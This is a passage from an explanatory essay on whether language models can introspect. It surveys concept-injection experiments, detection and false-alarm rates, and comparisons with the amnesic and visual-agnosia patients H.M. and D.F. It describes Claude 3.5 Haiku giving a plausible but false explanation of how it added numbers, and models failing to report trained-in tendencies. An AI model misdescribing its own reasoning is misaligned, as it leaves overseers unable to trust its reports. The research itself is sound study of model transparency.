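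A harder test gives a model preferences that no single word sums up. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make decisions for fictitious characters according to hidden preference formulas. After sustained training on the decisions alone, models could come to report the preferences accurately. The models that did so used more similar internal computations for deciding and reporting than the others did. A link of this kind between performing the task and reporting on it seems to be missing in the addition case.

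Models often fail to mention a learned tendency that they can be trained to report. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models various tendencies and asked about them. The models described their tendencies less than 10% of the time. The researchers then trained an add-on component on other models with known tendencies. With this component, the smallest model described its tendency 37.7% of the time and the largest 77.3%.

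Even accurate reports need not depend on special access, because an outsider might do as well from the same evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises two studies that tested this, with opposite results. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In the other, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

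### Detecting a planted pattern

To check a report about an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore put a known state into a model. He recorded the model's activations for a word such as "bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations during a conversation. He told the model beforehand that he might do this, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

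At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected word in about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own reply. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 words. Both their paper and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) scored noticing and naming separately. The table gives the rates for noticing alone, with the best layer for the first two models.

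| Model | Noticed an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Qwen and Llama named the right word in at most 13.9% and 12.9% of trials, respectively. When Qwen named a wrong word, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably tell what it is, and then fill in a common word.

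The Gemma results show that a model's denial can mean little. Developers train many models to deny having thoughts or inner states. Removing the tendency to refuse raised detection about sixfold, and the gain far exceeded the increase in false alarms.

A "yes" can be just as misleading. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models, an injection raises the probability of "yes" whatever the question. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen reported injections more often than it agreed to absurd questions at the settings they trusted most, but at one of these settings it still claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compared targeted changes with random ones of similar impact and found that seven of eight models reported the random changes more often.

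Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model may notice only that its state is unusual, not that someone has tampered with it. In the original experiment, the model's state was unusual on exactly the trials in which it had been tampered with. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open models often reported injections on these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt.

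This is a good objection to the claim that models monitor specifically their own states. It doesn't undermine the more modest finding, because a report that something is unusual can still be accurate and depend on the model's internal state.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations for one of nine short sentences it read, then asked it to identify that sentence rather than answer a yes-or-no question. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The finished base model, OLMo 3 32B, was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change in the first layer, but only 37.7% when they made it a few layers later.

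Early in training, the same model scored at chance, yet a simple statistical classifier picked out the altered sentence from the model's activations 98.3% of the time. D.F. also had information she could not report, but she used it herself when she posted the card. Rubin and colleagues showed only that an outside program could find the information in the model.

The classifier also scored 37.2%, above chance, on an untrained network. An altered sentence apparently leaves an obvious trace, so a model that learns to report the alteration may be unable to report anything else about its own workings.

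### Patients and models compared

| | H.M. | D.F. | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Traced the star better each day | Turned the card to fit the slot | Gave the right sum |
| Question | Have you done this before? | What angle is the slot? | How did you get that? |
| Answer | No | Little or no relation to the real angle | A method it had apparently not used |
| Damage | Much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides | Ventral stream, and some of the dorsal stream | None |
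| Who can answer correctly | Healthy people | Healthy people | No known comparison |

The patients mostly had nothing to report, and neither of them gave a detailed account of how they had done the task. One of the two men who learned the object pairs said only that somehow the hand goes for it.

There were exceptions, such as H.M. wrongly thinking he had sorted all the cards by one principle. Singh and colleagues cite a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson as evidence that healthy people also often make up explanations of their own behaviour. The model is therefore more like a healthy person explaining a choice than like either patient. Like the cyclist who can't explain balancing, the model can't state what it has learned, but unlike the cyclist, it gave an explanation anyway.

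Someone relying on the model's explanation could miss that it misdescribes the calculation. The explanation is fluent and mathematically valid, so a reader who checked every line would find no mistake. H.M.'s "no" was also false, but the researchers could tell because they had watched him practise the day before.

D.F.'s failure is a clue to what the damaged areas of her brain do in healthy people. Claude 3.5 Haiku has no such damage, and there is no reason to think that it could ever report how it adds. Its false answer therefore can't show that it has separate systems for adding and reporting, with a broken connection between them. It may never have learned to report its steps.

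Researchers can imitate brain damage by suppressing specific parts of a model, which is easier than finding a patient with the right injury. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used such interventions and found that noticing an injected concept and naming it depend on largely different mechanisms in different layers. This is evidence of separate components for noticing and naming, but not for adding and explaining.

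The addition case also does not show that the model adds "unconsciously". D.F.'s failure to report the angle is evidence that she was unaware of it because her reports of other things, such as colour, were reliable. Researchers have no comparable reason to treat a model's reports, true or false, as a guide to awareness. Lindsey explicitly sets aside the question of subjective experience in his injection experiments.

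The two paths gave the right answer, so the false explanation also does not mean that the sum is unreliable. But it does make the model's mistakes harder to predict. If the estimate were 101 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 105. Someone who believed the model's explanation would instead expect a forgotten carry, which gives 85.
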